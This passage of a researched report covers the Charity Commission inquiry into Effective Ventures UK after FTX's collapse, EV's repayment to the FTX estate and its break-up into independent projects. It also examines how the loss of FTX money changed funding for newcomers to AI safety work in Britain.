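On the day the inquiry ended, Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed it, saying it had "found no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use those words in its report. The closest official wording is in its press release, where the Charity Commission (2024) said it had found "no evidence of any improper conduct by the trustees".

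EV's summary is fair if wrongdoing means dishonesty or misconduct. The Commission did not accuse anyone of either, and it praised the trustees' response to the bankruptcy. It is less clear whether EV UK avoided mismanagement. The Commission's definition includes failures that may lead to the misuse of a charity's resources, and ignoring financial policies while spending grows quickly could plausibly count. The Commission called these failures "weaknesses", and neither accused the trustees of mismanagement nor expressly cleared them of it.

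EV also quoted the Charity Commission selectively. It welcomed the finding that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", but left out that "these things" were "weaknesses within the charity and its governance", so readers of its statement could not tell what it had needed to put right. It presented its larger finance team and stronger conflict-of-interest rules as improvements without mentioning the failures that had made them necessary, and it did not mention safeguarding.

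EV was more open in a separate notice to the movement's members, acknowledging that the two trustees' roles had sometimes been unclear and that it had lacked a formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. One member replied that EV had fallen below the Commission's standards in several areas and had since corrected the problems to the Commission's satisfaction. That is a better summary than "no wrongdoing". Another member was glad that the inquiry had found no evidence of malfeasance but was frustrated that a movement known for criticising ineffective charities had neglected basic controls in one of its own.

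The Charity Commission's press release gave a better impression of EV UK than the full report did. In it, the Commission mentioned better financial controls but did not explain that EV UK had failed to follow its old ones, and it left out safeguarding. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) gave much the same account.

### Wytham Abbey and other missing subjects

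The Commission's report does not mention Wytham Abbey. The Commission had said it would examine the trustees' relationships with funders, which could have included Open Philanthropy, the house's main donor, one of whose staff was an EV UK trustee. But the only funder it discussed was FTX. Nobody can cite the inquiry as approval or criticism of the purchase, because the Commission may have examined the purchase and found nothing worth reporting, or may not have examined it at all.

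The Commission gave FTX's bankruptcy as its reason for opening the inquiry, and there is no published evidence that Wytham Abbey influenced its decision. Criticism of the house spread online in early December 2022, and the inquiry opened later that month. However, EV UK had reported FTX's collapse to the Commission in November, and the trustees replied to the Commission's request for more information on 2 December.

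Even a full examination of the purchase would probably not have settled the argument within effective altruism. Charity law requires trustees to act in good faith, inform themselves properly, manage conflicts of interest and make a decision that a reasonable board could make. Many decisions can meet that test, including some that do much less good for the money than effective altruists would demand.

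The report also does not cover what checks EV UK made before accepting FTX's money. The Commission did not discuss the complaints about Bankman-Fried that some of the movement's leaders had heard in 2018, or whether the trustees should have asked more questions because of them. It praised the trustees for their actions after the collapse but did not decide whether they should have trusted FTX.

### How the outcome compares with other inquiries

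When the inquiry became public, members of the movement tried to predict the result from earlier cases. One of them, replying to Lempel, skimmed the ten oldest reports on the Commission's website. In about four cases, the organisation under investigation had closed. Four more had led to action over trustees, such as disqualifying them or appointing new ones. The others included an official warning, an action plan and one case of poor governance that fell short of misconduct, after which some trustees resigned. EV UK's outcome most resembles that last case.

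The count was rough, and the reports were a poor guide to EV UK's chances. Another member noticed that many inquiries began after trustees had done something obviously wrong, whereas EV UK had reported the problem itself, which had started with a donor. The member who made the count also suspected that the Commission opened inquiries into large charities more readily, but held their trustees to a higher standard.

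Some inquiries end much more harshly. Civil Society's *Regulator updates guidance as unmanaged conflict cases rise* (2026) describes one in which the Commission disqualified a married couple after finding several failings at two charities they managed. Bates Wells, a law firm that also acted for EV UK, reported that an inquiry into money held by Sikh Youth UK led to the conviction of two people under section 60 of the Charities Act, which covers giving the Commission false information and hiding or destroying documents. One received a suspended four-month prison sentence and 80 hours of unpaid work. In EV UK's case, the Commission said the trustees had cooperated fully and kept it informed.

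The inquiry into Muffin Pug Rescue, a small animal charity, began in May 2022 and also involved conflicts of interest. According to Withers' *Charity Commission inquiry Muffin Pug Rescue*, a mother and her son had been its only trustees for almost three years, although its rules required at least three. Both could sign for payments from its bank account. If one had a conflict, the only person left to make the decision was a close relative. EV UK was short of trustees too, but it had people without links to FTX who could take over when Beckstead and MacAskill left the room.

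## The repayment to FTX's creditors and the break-up of Effective Ventures

While the Charity Commission was still investigating EV UK, both Effective Ventures charities negotiated with FTX's bankruptcy estate and agreed to return everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV announced this on 13 December 2023 and said in the same statement that it would spin off its projects as independent organisations.

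### How much each charity paid

Effective Ventures put the joint payment at $26,786,503. The Charity Commission's inquiry report gives EV UK's share as $4,246,503, which leaves $22,540,000, or 84 per cent, for EV US. EV UK's accounts record its share as £3,340,021. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) reports that EV UK confirmed a figure of $4.3 million to a reporter in January 2024.

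Some news outlets wrongly attributed the whole sum to the British charity. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* said the charity under investigation had received $26.8 million, more than six times the real figure. BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues* made the same mistake. The mistake was easy to make because EV's statement used "EV" for both charities and gave only the total.

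A note in the accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) probably lists the FTX Foundation's donations in dollars but marks them as pounds. It gives £1,478,708 for the year to June 2022 and £2,766,546 for the following year, and the total of 4,245,254 nearly matches the Commission's figure of $4,246,503. If the amounts were in pounds, the total would be about £900,000 more than EV UK repaid, which would contradict the claim that it returned everything. If they are in dollars, the foundation gave EV UK about £1.2 million in the year to June 2022, not £1.48 million.

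### Where the money came from

EV UK paid its share from the FTX money it had set aside after the bankruptcy. That fund held £3.58 million, and £240,270 remained after the payment. In return, the estate gave up all possible claims against the charity.

EV said that all the money for the joint settlement came either from FTX or from other donors who knew about and supported this use. FTX's unspent money therefore did not cover the whole settlement. EV UK did not need any help with its share, so the other donors must have contributed to EV US's share. EV did not name them or say how much they gave.

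EV also promised that new donations would not pay for the settlement. Without that promise, someone giving to 80,000 Hours might have feared that the money would go to FTX's creditors.

The promise covered only the settlement, and FTX's collapse cost EV UK money in other ways. Both charities had run the Atlas Fellowship, the programme for teenagers. FTX's money for it went to EV US, while EV UK paid some of the bills. When EV US froze what was left of that money, EV UK had to cover £1.4 million of spending from its unrestricted funds. It covered another £138,000 for Project Solve, a programme for young people that closed because FTX had been its only funder. Unlike Wytham Abbey, EV UK's accommodation building in Oxford, Lakeside, depended partly on FTX. The charity had expected FTX's foundation to pay towards it, but the money never came.

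EV UK also spent heavily on lawyers and other advisers. Its professional fees rose from £168,000 in the year to June 2022 to £1.94 million the next year, then fell to £1.74 million the year after. Fees for the two later years totalled £3.7 million, more than EV UK's share of the settlement. The accounts do not separate fees for work on FTX from those for the inquiry, the break-up or other work. EV UK charged its central costs to its projects, so the projects' donors probably helped to pay these fees, although they paid nothing towards the settlement.

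### Whether EV should have repaid everything

EV had good legal reasons to settle. FTX's 2022 gifts were recent enough for the estate to pursue as fraudulent transfers, and EV could not count on a court accepting its charitable work as a defence. EV was also in a weaker position than most grantees, because two of its trustees had worked with FTX's foundation, and the estate's lawyers could have questioned them at length.

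Full repayment was still expensive, since defendants usually settle for less than the whole claim. If EV had a 60 per cent chance of losing in court and would have spent $3 million on lawyers, fighting the case would have cost about $19 million on average (0.6 × $26.8 million plus $3 million). With the same legal costs, full repayment would have been cheaper than going to court only if the chance of losing was at least 89 per cent.

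This calculation leaves out the value of a quick and final agreement. EV could hardly transfer its projects and their money to new organisations while a creditor might still claim some of that money, and it announced the break-up only once it considered the dispute over.

The moral argument for repayment was that Bankman-Fried had taken the money from customers who never agreed to give it to charity. EV's leaders had also helped make him respectable, so EV bore more responsibility than a student who had only accepted a grant.

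On the other hand, EV had already spent some of the money in good faith, and replacing it used donations that could have paid for other charitable work. The repayment also probably helped FTX's customers less than its supporters had hoped, because the estate later raised so much from other sources. EV did not know this when it settled.

EV kept the gifts it had received from Bankman-Fried's companies and foundation in 2018 and 2019, which made up about a tenth of the total they had given it. FTX did not open until 2019, so little of that money could have belonged to its customers. The estate would also have struggled to recover gifts that old.

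Under English law, trustees generally need the Commission's permission to give away a charity's money solely because they feel morally obliged to, but they can settle a legal claim when this is in the charity's interests. The estate's claim therefore allowed EV UK's trustees to repay it, which many of EV's critics thought they should do anyway.

### The Mintz investigation

Soon after FTX collapsed, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. Halperin (2023) wrote that his team reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. The team finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud.

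Evidence from Bankman-Fried's trial supports this. Three of his colleagues testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. They were cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of lighter sentences, but had no obvious reason to protect EV.

EV published only this conclusion. It said a fuller account could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, the rule that protects communications between lawyers and their clients. A client who publishes part of a lawyer's findings may have to give the rest to opponents in court. This risk was serious for EV because its regulator was still investigating it, although it had already settled with the estate.

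The published conclusion left out much of what people in the movement wanted to know. EV's leaders could have been unaware of the fraud and still have ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty or accepted his money without proper checks. EV acknowledged that whether its leaders knew of a crime was not the only concern.

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, a post on the EA Forum, called for a wider inquiry. It asked what leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's conduct after the 2018 dispute at Alameda, and whether a group of them had ignored a warning, four months before the collapse, that he was under criminal investigation. It also criticised EV for presenting changes to its boards as reform, when one trustee, Rebecca Kagan, had resigned because she thought there had been too little reform. EV UK did replace its trustees, although this does not explain what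 the earlier ones knew. The filings in Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* show that by the end of March 2024 nobody who had been a trustee when FTX collapsed was still on the board.

Some members also argued that if Mintz had cleared the leaders of carelessness as well, EV would surely have said so. The inference is reasonable, but EV's silence is fairly weak evidence. Suppose there was an even chance that the unpublished findings were embarrassing, and that EV would have published favourable findings 30 per cent of the time and embarrassing ones never. Its silence then raises the chance that they were embarrassing from 50 to 59 per cent. The increase is small because the concerns about privilege and confidentiality would have applied to favourable findings too. Other members doubted that a wider inquiry would find much, because rumours are a poor way to detect fraud.

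EV later admitted in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that it had made mistakes that harmed the community. The author thought people found it hard to recognise this harm while distinguishing mistakes from reasonable decisions that had turned out badly.

### Why EV released its projects

In November 2023, EV UK's trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations. EV said that sharing a legal structure had made it easy to start new projects, but many were now well established and needed their own. The events of the previous year had also made the disadvantages of centralisation much clearer.

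The break-up was only partly a response to FTX. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* says that its leaders had considered leaving at various points over the previous three years, so the idea predated FTX's failure. They looked into it again in May 2023. They wanted a board and support staff suited to their own work, and less exposure to the financial, legal and reputational risks of other projects. The first two reasons would have applied to any growing organisation, but FTX had made the third much more pressing.

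The Charity Commission did not order the break-up, and EV UK could afford to continue. Its trustees considered its finances satisfactory, and its existing donors were still paying for all its work.

### How the projects left

EV expected the whole process to take one or two years. Most projects met that schedule, but CEA did not.

| Project | Date it left EV UK | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | Year to June 2023 | Separate legal body |
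| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 | Independent organisation |
| BlueDot Impact | 29 February 2024 | Independent organisation |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | British and American charities, with a Canadian body to follow |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 | Independent organisation |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | Independent organisation |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | British non-profit company and separate British charity |
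| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 | Independent organisation |
| EA Funds | Did not leave separately | Part of CEA from 1 July 2025 |
| CEA | Still part of EV in early 2026 | Planned independent organisation |

Independence changed the projects' administration more than their services. Giving What We Can welcomed full control of its operations and kept its mission. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported more control over its systems and staff benefits, and did not expect independence to change its programmes. It had recently decided to focus on careers that help AI go well, but did not link this to leaving EV.

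The new 80,000 Hours consists of a company, which runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service, and a charity, which receives donations and owns the intellectual property. When the organisation announced its departure, the charity's three trustees were EV's chief lawyer, who was about to join CEA, and the chief operating officers of CEA and Longview. These trustees know the work well, but people from EV's old projects still oversee one another, so conflicts of interest remain likely.

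The break-up protected each project's money from claims against the others, but did much less to reduce their reliance on the same donor. Open Philanthropy still funded much of their work, and one of its staff sat on the board of the 80,000 Hours company.

Each new organisation also had to replace the finance, legal and personnel staff it had shared. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) expanded its operations team from five people to 16 during 2025, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). CEA recruited nine people from EV's operations team that year, so at least some of this growth came from existing jobs moving between organisations. EV UK's support costs, including professional fees, fell from £7.5 million in the year to June 2023 to £4.4 million two years later. Nobody has published total administrative spending for all the projects, so it is unclear whether they now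 spend more than they did together.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had announced its own departure in January 2024. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, it said it wanted operations and governance better suited to its needs. Two years later it was the only project left, and a forum member asked why it was still leaving. CEA answered that it wanted a simpler structure. For example, Effective Ventures needs one chief executive in Britain and another in America, while the new CEA will need only one. CEA did not explain the delay in detail, but said that working in several countries complicated the legal requirements.

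### What the accounts show

EV UK's income fell to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, from £31.7 million the year before. Its spending rose slightly, to £37.5 million.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | Income from Open Philanthropy | Average number of staff | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £62.0m | £58.3m | £39.0m | 102 | £46.9m |
| 2024 | £31.7m | £35.3m | £14.4m | 109 | £43.3m |
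| 2025 | £12.1m | £37.5m | £7.1m | 68 | £17.8m |

EV UK's 2025 spending figure overstates its activity because it includes the £8.6 million write-down of Wytham Abbey, which reduced the house's recorded value but involved no payment. The figure also includes £13.4 million in grants and £15.5 million for staff, events and other costs.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) made some of its grants to projects that were leaving it. It lists £4,908,020 for Giving What We Can's new British charity and £305,889 for Non-Trivial, a total of £5.2 million, or 14 per cent of all its spending and 39 per cent of its grants.

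Most of Giving What We Can's £4.9 million was probably donations meant for other charities. Its website collects donations for causes such as malaria prevention, and the EV UK fund that held these donations fell from £6.3 million to £65,000 during the year. The new charity took over passing them on.

EV UK also gave £1.75 million to EV US. Most or all of this was probably for 80,000 Hours, since grants recorded under that project rose from £47,000 to £1.8 million in the same year. If EV US then passed it to the new 80,000 Hours, transfers to departing projects totalled about £7 million, or 19 per cent of spending. Excluding these transfers and the write-down, EV UK spent between £22 million and £24 million, about a third less than the previous year.

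EV UK's income fell in 2025 partly because projects that had become independent could receive their grants directly. That would have happened even if donors had given the projects just as much as before. But Open Philanthropy's contribution had already fallen by £24.6 million the previous year, when most of the larger projects were still inside EV UK. Some of that earlier fall may be due to the timing of grants that cover several years, so it is impossible to tell from the accounts alone how much support the projects lost.

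Staff numbers fell, but EV UK made no redundancy or termination payments in the year to June 2025, which suggests that most of those who left moved with their projects or went for other reasons. The charity's future rent commitments fell from £3.5 million to £55,000 as it transferred its leases.

### EV at the end of 2026

EV UK's trustees first expected the charity to wind down "in 2025 or beyond" and later changed this to 2026 or beyond. They no longer prepare the accounts on the assumption that the charity will continue. The auditors drew attention to this but approved the accounts without reservations.

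At the end of June 2025, EV UK still had £17.8 million, including Wytham Abbey, valued at its eventual sale price of £6 million. Donors had restricted £11.7 million to particular purposes, including £6.2 million for CEA and £4 million for EA Funds' grants. The charity therefore cannot close until it has passed this money on or spent it as the donors intended.

CEA planned to leave in early or mid-2026, but its departure remains unconfirmed. In May 2026, Companies House records showed no application to dissolve EV UK, and the charity was still on the regulator's register in July. It has three trustees and no plans to take on new projects. CEA, which now includes EA Funds, is the only project it has left to release.

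## How the loss of funding affected entry to AI safety work in Britain

EV's repayment settled its debt to FTX's estate, but the Future Fund had also promised money directly to students and researchers in Britain. Few direct losses there are known. The indirect effect was larger, because the Future Fund's collapse made other funders stricter, including with people who had never applied to it. For about a year, small grants for people to try AI safety work became much harder to win, though no harder than in 2020.

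### The Future Fund's British grants

In 2022 the Future Fund published a list of grants with a sentence or two about each, and archived copies survive. The list rarely gave the recipient's country, so the table includes only grants with an obvious British connection. Howcroft (2023) reported the grant to Korbinian Kettnaker in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*.

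| Recipient | Award | Purpose | What became of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $15m | Grants for global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work | EV returned whatever it had received |
| CEA | $13.94m | Conferences, student groups and online resources | EV returned whatever it had received |
| Non-Trivial | $1m | Career planning for teenagers | FTX had probably paid most of it by June 2022; EV later returned FTX's money |
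| Giving What We Can | $700,000 | Encouraging people to give effectively | EV returned whatever it had received |
| Legal Priorities Project | $480,000 | Two new staff, and a summer institute in Oxford for law students from outside America | Unknown |
| Gabriel Recchia, University of Cambridge | $380,000 | Language models that find flaws in other models' arguments | Unknown |
| Cecil Abungu, University of Cambridge | $160,000 | A book on longtermist ideas in African thought | Unknown |
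| Korbinian Kettnaker, University of Cambridge | $158,000 | A doctorate in the philosophy of computer science | Never arrived |
| A student at the London School of Economics | $50,000 | A master's degree | Unknown |
| A student visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | $7,500 | A summer of research | Unknown |

Longview and CEA account for nine-tenths of the total. Longview's award was the largest, but the FTX Future Fund meant it for a wide range of longtermist causes, so little of it would have reached people starting out in AI safety. CEA's award mattered far more to them, because many first heard of the field at CEA's conferences or in the student groups it supported.

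No public record shows when FTX paid each award, but the totals give a rough minimum for what went unpaid. The awards to EV's projects, including $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, total $35.6 million, and EV received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If FTX meant to pay all of these awards through EV, at least $8.8 million never arrived. EV then paid the FTX estate as much as it had received, so in the end FTX funded none of these projects.

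Most of the affected projects survived. Open Philanthropy awarded CEA $11 million for general support in June 2023, and Non-Trivial and Giving What We Can are now independent organisations. EV UK's Project Solve closed, but it is unclear whether it had any connection with AI. No British AI safety course, fellowship or research group is publicly known to have closed because of the FTX collapse. Smaller cuts would be harder to spot, since an organisation that reduces a summer fellowship from 20 places to 12 has little reason to announce it.

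The number of individual newcomers who lost money is also uncertain, but it was probably small. By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund's regrantors had made 60 AI grants worldwide. If a quarter went to people in Britain, that would be 15 grants. Doubling this to allow for grants made between then and the collapse gives 30, and FTX had already paid some of those.

An American student gave Howcroft a much higher estimate. Judging from online groups, the student believed that hundreds of university students had each received between $10,000 and $50,000. But by June the fund had made only 119 grants below $50,000 across all fields and countries. The student may have been counting people FTX supported through larger programmes, such as the summer course for up to 100 students.

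### Two Cambridge researchers

Kettnaker began his doctorate in October 2022, expecting it to take four years. His fees were about £27,000 a year, and he planned to live on a stipend of £18,000 a year. At the exchange rate Howcroft used, his grant was worth about £127,000, enough to cover just under three years of those costs.

The money had still not arrived by November, but he expected it before his first end-of-term bill. When he read that FTX was collapsing, he did not realise at first that it would affect him. His college gave him until 31 January to find another funder. He could not, and left on 1 February after asking the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year.

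Kettnaker's case shows how badly a missing grant can hurt someone at the start of a career, but it is weak evidence that British AI safety lost a researcher. Howcroft gives Kettnaker's field as the philosophy of computer science and does not connect his work with AI safety. The two subjects can overlap, but the Future Fund's support does not show that his work involved AI safety, because the fund paid for many kinds of research.

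For his AI safety work, Recchia planned to train language models to find mistakes in other models' arguments, then test whether this helped non-experts judge those arguments. The work matters because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Open Philanthropy later gave Modulo Research $408,255 over two years for work that Recchia leads. Part of the work uses "sandwiching", in which people who lack expertise in a subject try to get reliable work from a model and experts then check the results. This is similar enough to his FTX project to look like a continuation, but Open Philanthropy did not describe the grant as a replacement. There is no public information on whether FTX ever paid him.

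Recchia had a research record that another funder could assess, while Kettnaker was a month into his doctorate when FTX failed. This may explain why Recchia found funding and Kettnaker did not, but they also worked on different subjects, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

People whom FTX had already paid had to worry about clawbacks instead. On 5 February 2023, FTX asked everyone who had received money from its bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month. Mark Felger, an American lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people in Europe and the United States had contacted him about Future Fund grants of $100,000 to $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

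### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but when FTX collapsed in November 2022, it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI, because it expected many of FTX's grantees to apply to it instead. It kept its existing promises and continued to approve some urgent grants, especially small ones.

FTX's collapse was only part of the reason Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding. Its capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta shares had lost value, and more people were entering the fields it supported. It would probably have become stricter even if FTX had survived, though more slowly.

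Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist funding commitments lasted little more than a month. It then applied its new standard to the longtermist grants it had made over the previous 18 months. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, about 40 per cent of that money would clearly have qualified, and another 30 per cent would have qualified under certain conditions. Holden Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55 per cent.

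Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now needed a funder. The 45 per cent figure therefore did not mean a cut of that size in its spending. Stronger projects that had lost FTX's support could displace weaker ones, so some people who had never dealt with FTX would lose their grants even if the budget stayed the same.

One of the conditions probably worked against beginners. Staff could approve a grant from the weaker 30 per cent if it took little time to investigate. A small grant to an unknown student may take nearly as long to check as a much larger one to a familiar organisation, and so use more staff time per pound. Open Philanthropy did not report how beginners fared under this rule, and its percentages measure money, so they don't show how many people it would have turned away.

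Forum members disagreed about how far the bar for funding should rise. One argued that the bankruptcy had not changed the applicants or their ideas, so each remaining dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This member wanted Open Philanthropy to ask the Future Fund's old team which grants it had been keenest on, and to start with those. Another replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project was worth funding, and preferred to give people about three months' money to move on to other work.

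### Emergency grants

In November Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. They could apply if FTX had not paid them in full, or if it had but they wanted to set the money aside for its creditors.

Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on helping individual grantees change their career plans, across all countries and fields. This excludes its separate grants to affected organisations. The money would have funded 20 people at $37,500 each, the amount FTX had awarded one researcher for three months of AI safety work, or fewer than five people at the size of Kettnaker's grant. The scheme could give people time to find something else, but it could not replace the funding for many doctorates.

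Nonlinear, a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, offered less than $10,000 to grantees who needed money immediately. The application form took under ten minutes to complete. The budget was small and came from Nonlinear's staff and other donors.

Doctoral students were also unlucky with timing. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, offered fellowships for doctorates on existential risk from AI, including at British universities. Its 2022 deadline was 15 November, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

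### The squeeze on smaller funds

Many people without a job in AI safety applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which was part of EV's EA Funds. The fund mainly made small grants to individuals and new projects, and AI safety was one of its main subjects. It had grown quickly before FTX failed, as the table shows. The 2020 figures come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair. Those for the next period come from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and those for the last come from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

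| Period | Grants | Total | Average per month | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3m | $108,000 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2m | $760,000 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4m | $488,000 | 19% |

An applicant's chances therefore fell by about half. The drop may have been larger, because the middle period includes more than five months after the bankruptcy. It could also have been smaller, because Bergal's figures for March 2022 to March 2023 give an acceptance rate of only 30 per cent. If the fund had accepted 30 to 37 per cent of the 825 applications it considered in the last period, it would have approved roughly 90 to 150 more. Those applications came from many countries, and some were for work outside AI. Even so, this estimate suggests that more people missed out because the fund became more selective than because FTX broke its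 promises.

The loss looks even greater if the Future Fund's own small grants are included. The Future Fund made 119 grants below $50,000 in its first three and a half months, or about 34 a month. The Long-Term Future Fund was then making about 20 grants a month. By 2023–24 the Future Fund was gone and the Long-Term Future Fund was making only 13 a month.

The late 2023 figures were still better than those for 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund made fewer than three grants a month and accepted a smaller share of applications. A student who applied in late 2023 was much less likely to get a grant than one who applied in early 2022, but slightly more likely than one who applied before the boom. It seems fair to say that FTX's collapse ended an unusually generous period and hurt people who had planned their careers around that level of funding.

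Applications to the fund began rising before FTX failed. The monthly average was 35 in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Most of 2022 came before the bankruptcy, so grantees stranded by FTX cannot explain the first increase. They may explain some of the second, but so may ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022 and drew many more people's attention to AI. In the last period in the table, the fund considered only about 75 applications a month, so a shortage of money must explain much of the fall in acceptances.

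Bergal and colleagues raised the fund's bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for longtermist work. They would have rejected 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year under the new standard. In July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million left, about one month's spending, and its managers put on hold the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that had passed the higher bar.

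Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022. The fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), explained that Open Philanthropy was replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer of two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Both organisations wanted the fund to become more independent, and Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk to its own reputation. But under this arrangement, the fund lost three dollars for every dollar by which other donors reduced their giving. Donations had already fallen, which Linch attributed to FTX's collapse and to losses in technology shares and cryptocurrency.

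The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supported people and projects building the movement, was in a worse position. It had relied on Open Philanthropy for 84 per cent of its money in 2022. Its managers wanted $5 million over six months but, without an appeal to donors, expected $1.2 million, including the matching money. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wanted $6.2 million and expected $2.1 million.

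Some of the people waiting had already trained for AI safety work. Oliver Habryka, also one of the fund's managers, reported many applications from recent participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. They wanted to continue the research they had begun there and could not wait long for an answer. Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford.

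The managers also had to decide how much to pay each person. Habryka's rule of thumb had been to pay grantees 30 per cent less than they could earn in industry. After FTX failed, he was undecided about whether to pay much less, which would make the money go further but might drive talented people into ordinary technology jobs.

The worst of the shortage was brief. By 13 September 2023 the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the Long-Term Future Fund and $500,000 for the Infrastructure Fund, and Open Philanthropy's matching tripled both amounts. Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund's bar for funding had peaked around then and had since returned to roughly its early 2023 level, which was still higher than before the bankruptcy.

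### Government money

The British government soon became a much larger source of money for AI safety. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It hires researchers to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, so it added jobs in Britain at the last stage of entry to the field, where EV had done least.

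The institute also pays for research elsewhere. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its funding has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and 60 won grants. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026.

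These sums are large by the Future Fund's standards. In its first three and a half months, the fund committed about $20 million to AI worldwide, a rate of nearly $70 million a year. It could not have honestly kept up that rate, because FTX was already using its customers' deposits. The government's £27 million would have covered all of the Future Fund's grants below $50,000 more than 15 times over.

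The Alignment Project is international, and the institute has not said how much of the £27 million will go to people in Britain. The three projects it gave as examples have leaders in North America. Subtracting FTX's lost British grants from the £27 million therefore does not give Britain's net gain.

### Whether the new money reaches beginners

Much of the money goes to people who already have research posts. The AI Security Institute describes its grants as work with "leading researchers, institutions, and organisations", and the three examples from the Alignment Project fit that description. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the organisation behind one, and professors at Yale, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford lead the other two. The full list of 60 may include less famous people, since announcements usually begin with the best-known names.

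Open Philanthropy gave $5.4 million to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the university. It also gave £300,000 to Nicola Paoletti and Osvaldo Simeone, academics at King's College London, to develop ways of detecting harmful or deceptive behaviour in language models, according to the college's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025).

A grant to a professor can still help beginners, because professors hire them. The Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger $200,000 for computing and researchers' stipends when he was setting up an AI safety group at Cambridge. Lauro Langosco, one of Krueger's doctoral students, later helped the fund assess applications. This route works well for people who can win a doctoral place and spend several years on it, but it is less useful to a mathematics undergraduate who wants to spend one summer finding out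 whether the work suits her.

Some of the newer funding is meant for people like her. Longterm Wiki's *Future Impact Group — Research Mentorship Program* records $219,133 from Open Philanthropy in December 2024 for an Oxford group whose mentorship programme covers AI safety and policy. This is about 4 per cent of the grant to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, though mentoring costs far less than employing a team of researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave $121,575 to Robert Miles, a British video-maker who introduces AI safety to a wide audience and whose website answers newcomers' questions.

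Britain now has more AI safety jobs and research money than in 2022, and still has some support for beginners. Small, quick grants to unknown people have been the hardest thing to replace. Few institutions are well suited to making them, because a large funder can spend its budget with much less work by making a few big grants to people it already knows.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

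Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the FTX collapse, but the timing alone does not show that the collapse caused the closure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005, and it was one of the first places to study the risks of advanced AI. It also trained newcomers, so its closure removed a way into the field. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a grant of $939,263 from Open Philanthropy for doctoral posts there.

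In its closing statement, the institute attributed its closure to growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, the part of the university it belonged to, and did not blame FTX. From 2020 onwards, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

This is one side's version of a dispute, but the dates support it. The freeze began about two years before FTX failed, and before the Future Fund existed. GovAI, which had started inside the institute, left Oxford in November 2021, when FTX's wealth was near its peak. While the freeze lasted, more money from FTX would not have let the institute hire anyone. The Future Fund's $7,500 for a visiting student was too small to affect the institute's survival.

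FTX's collapse could still have made it harder for the staff to continue as an independent organisation, as GovAI had done, when the faculty decided to let the contracts lapse. Raising money for this would have been much easier in early 2022 than in late 2023. But there is no public evidence that they tried and failed for lack of money, and the dispute with the faculty is enough to explain the closure.

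## How the damage to reputation affected recruitment

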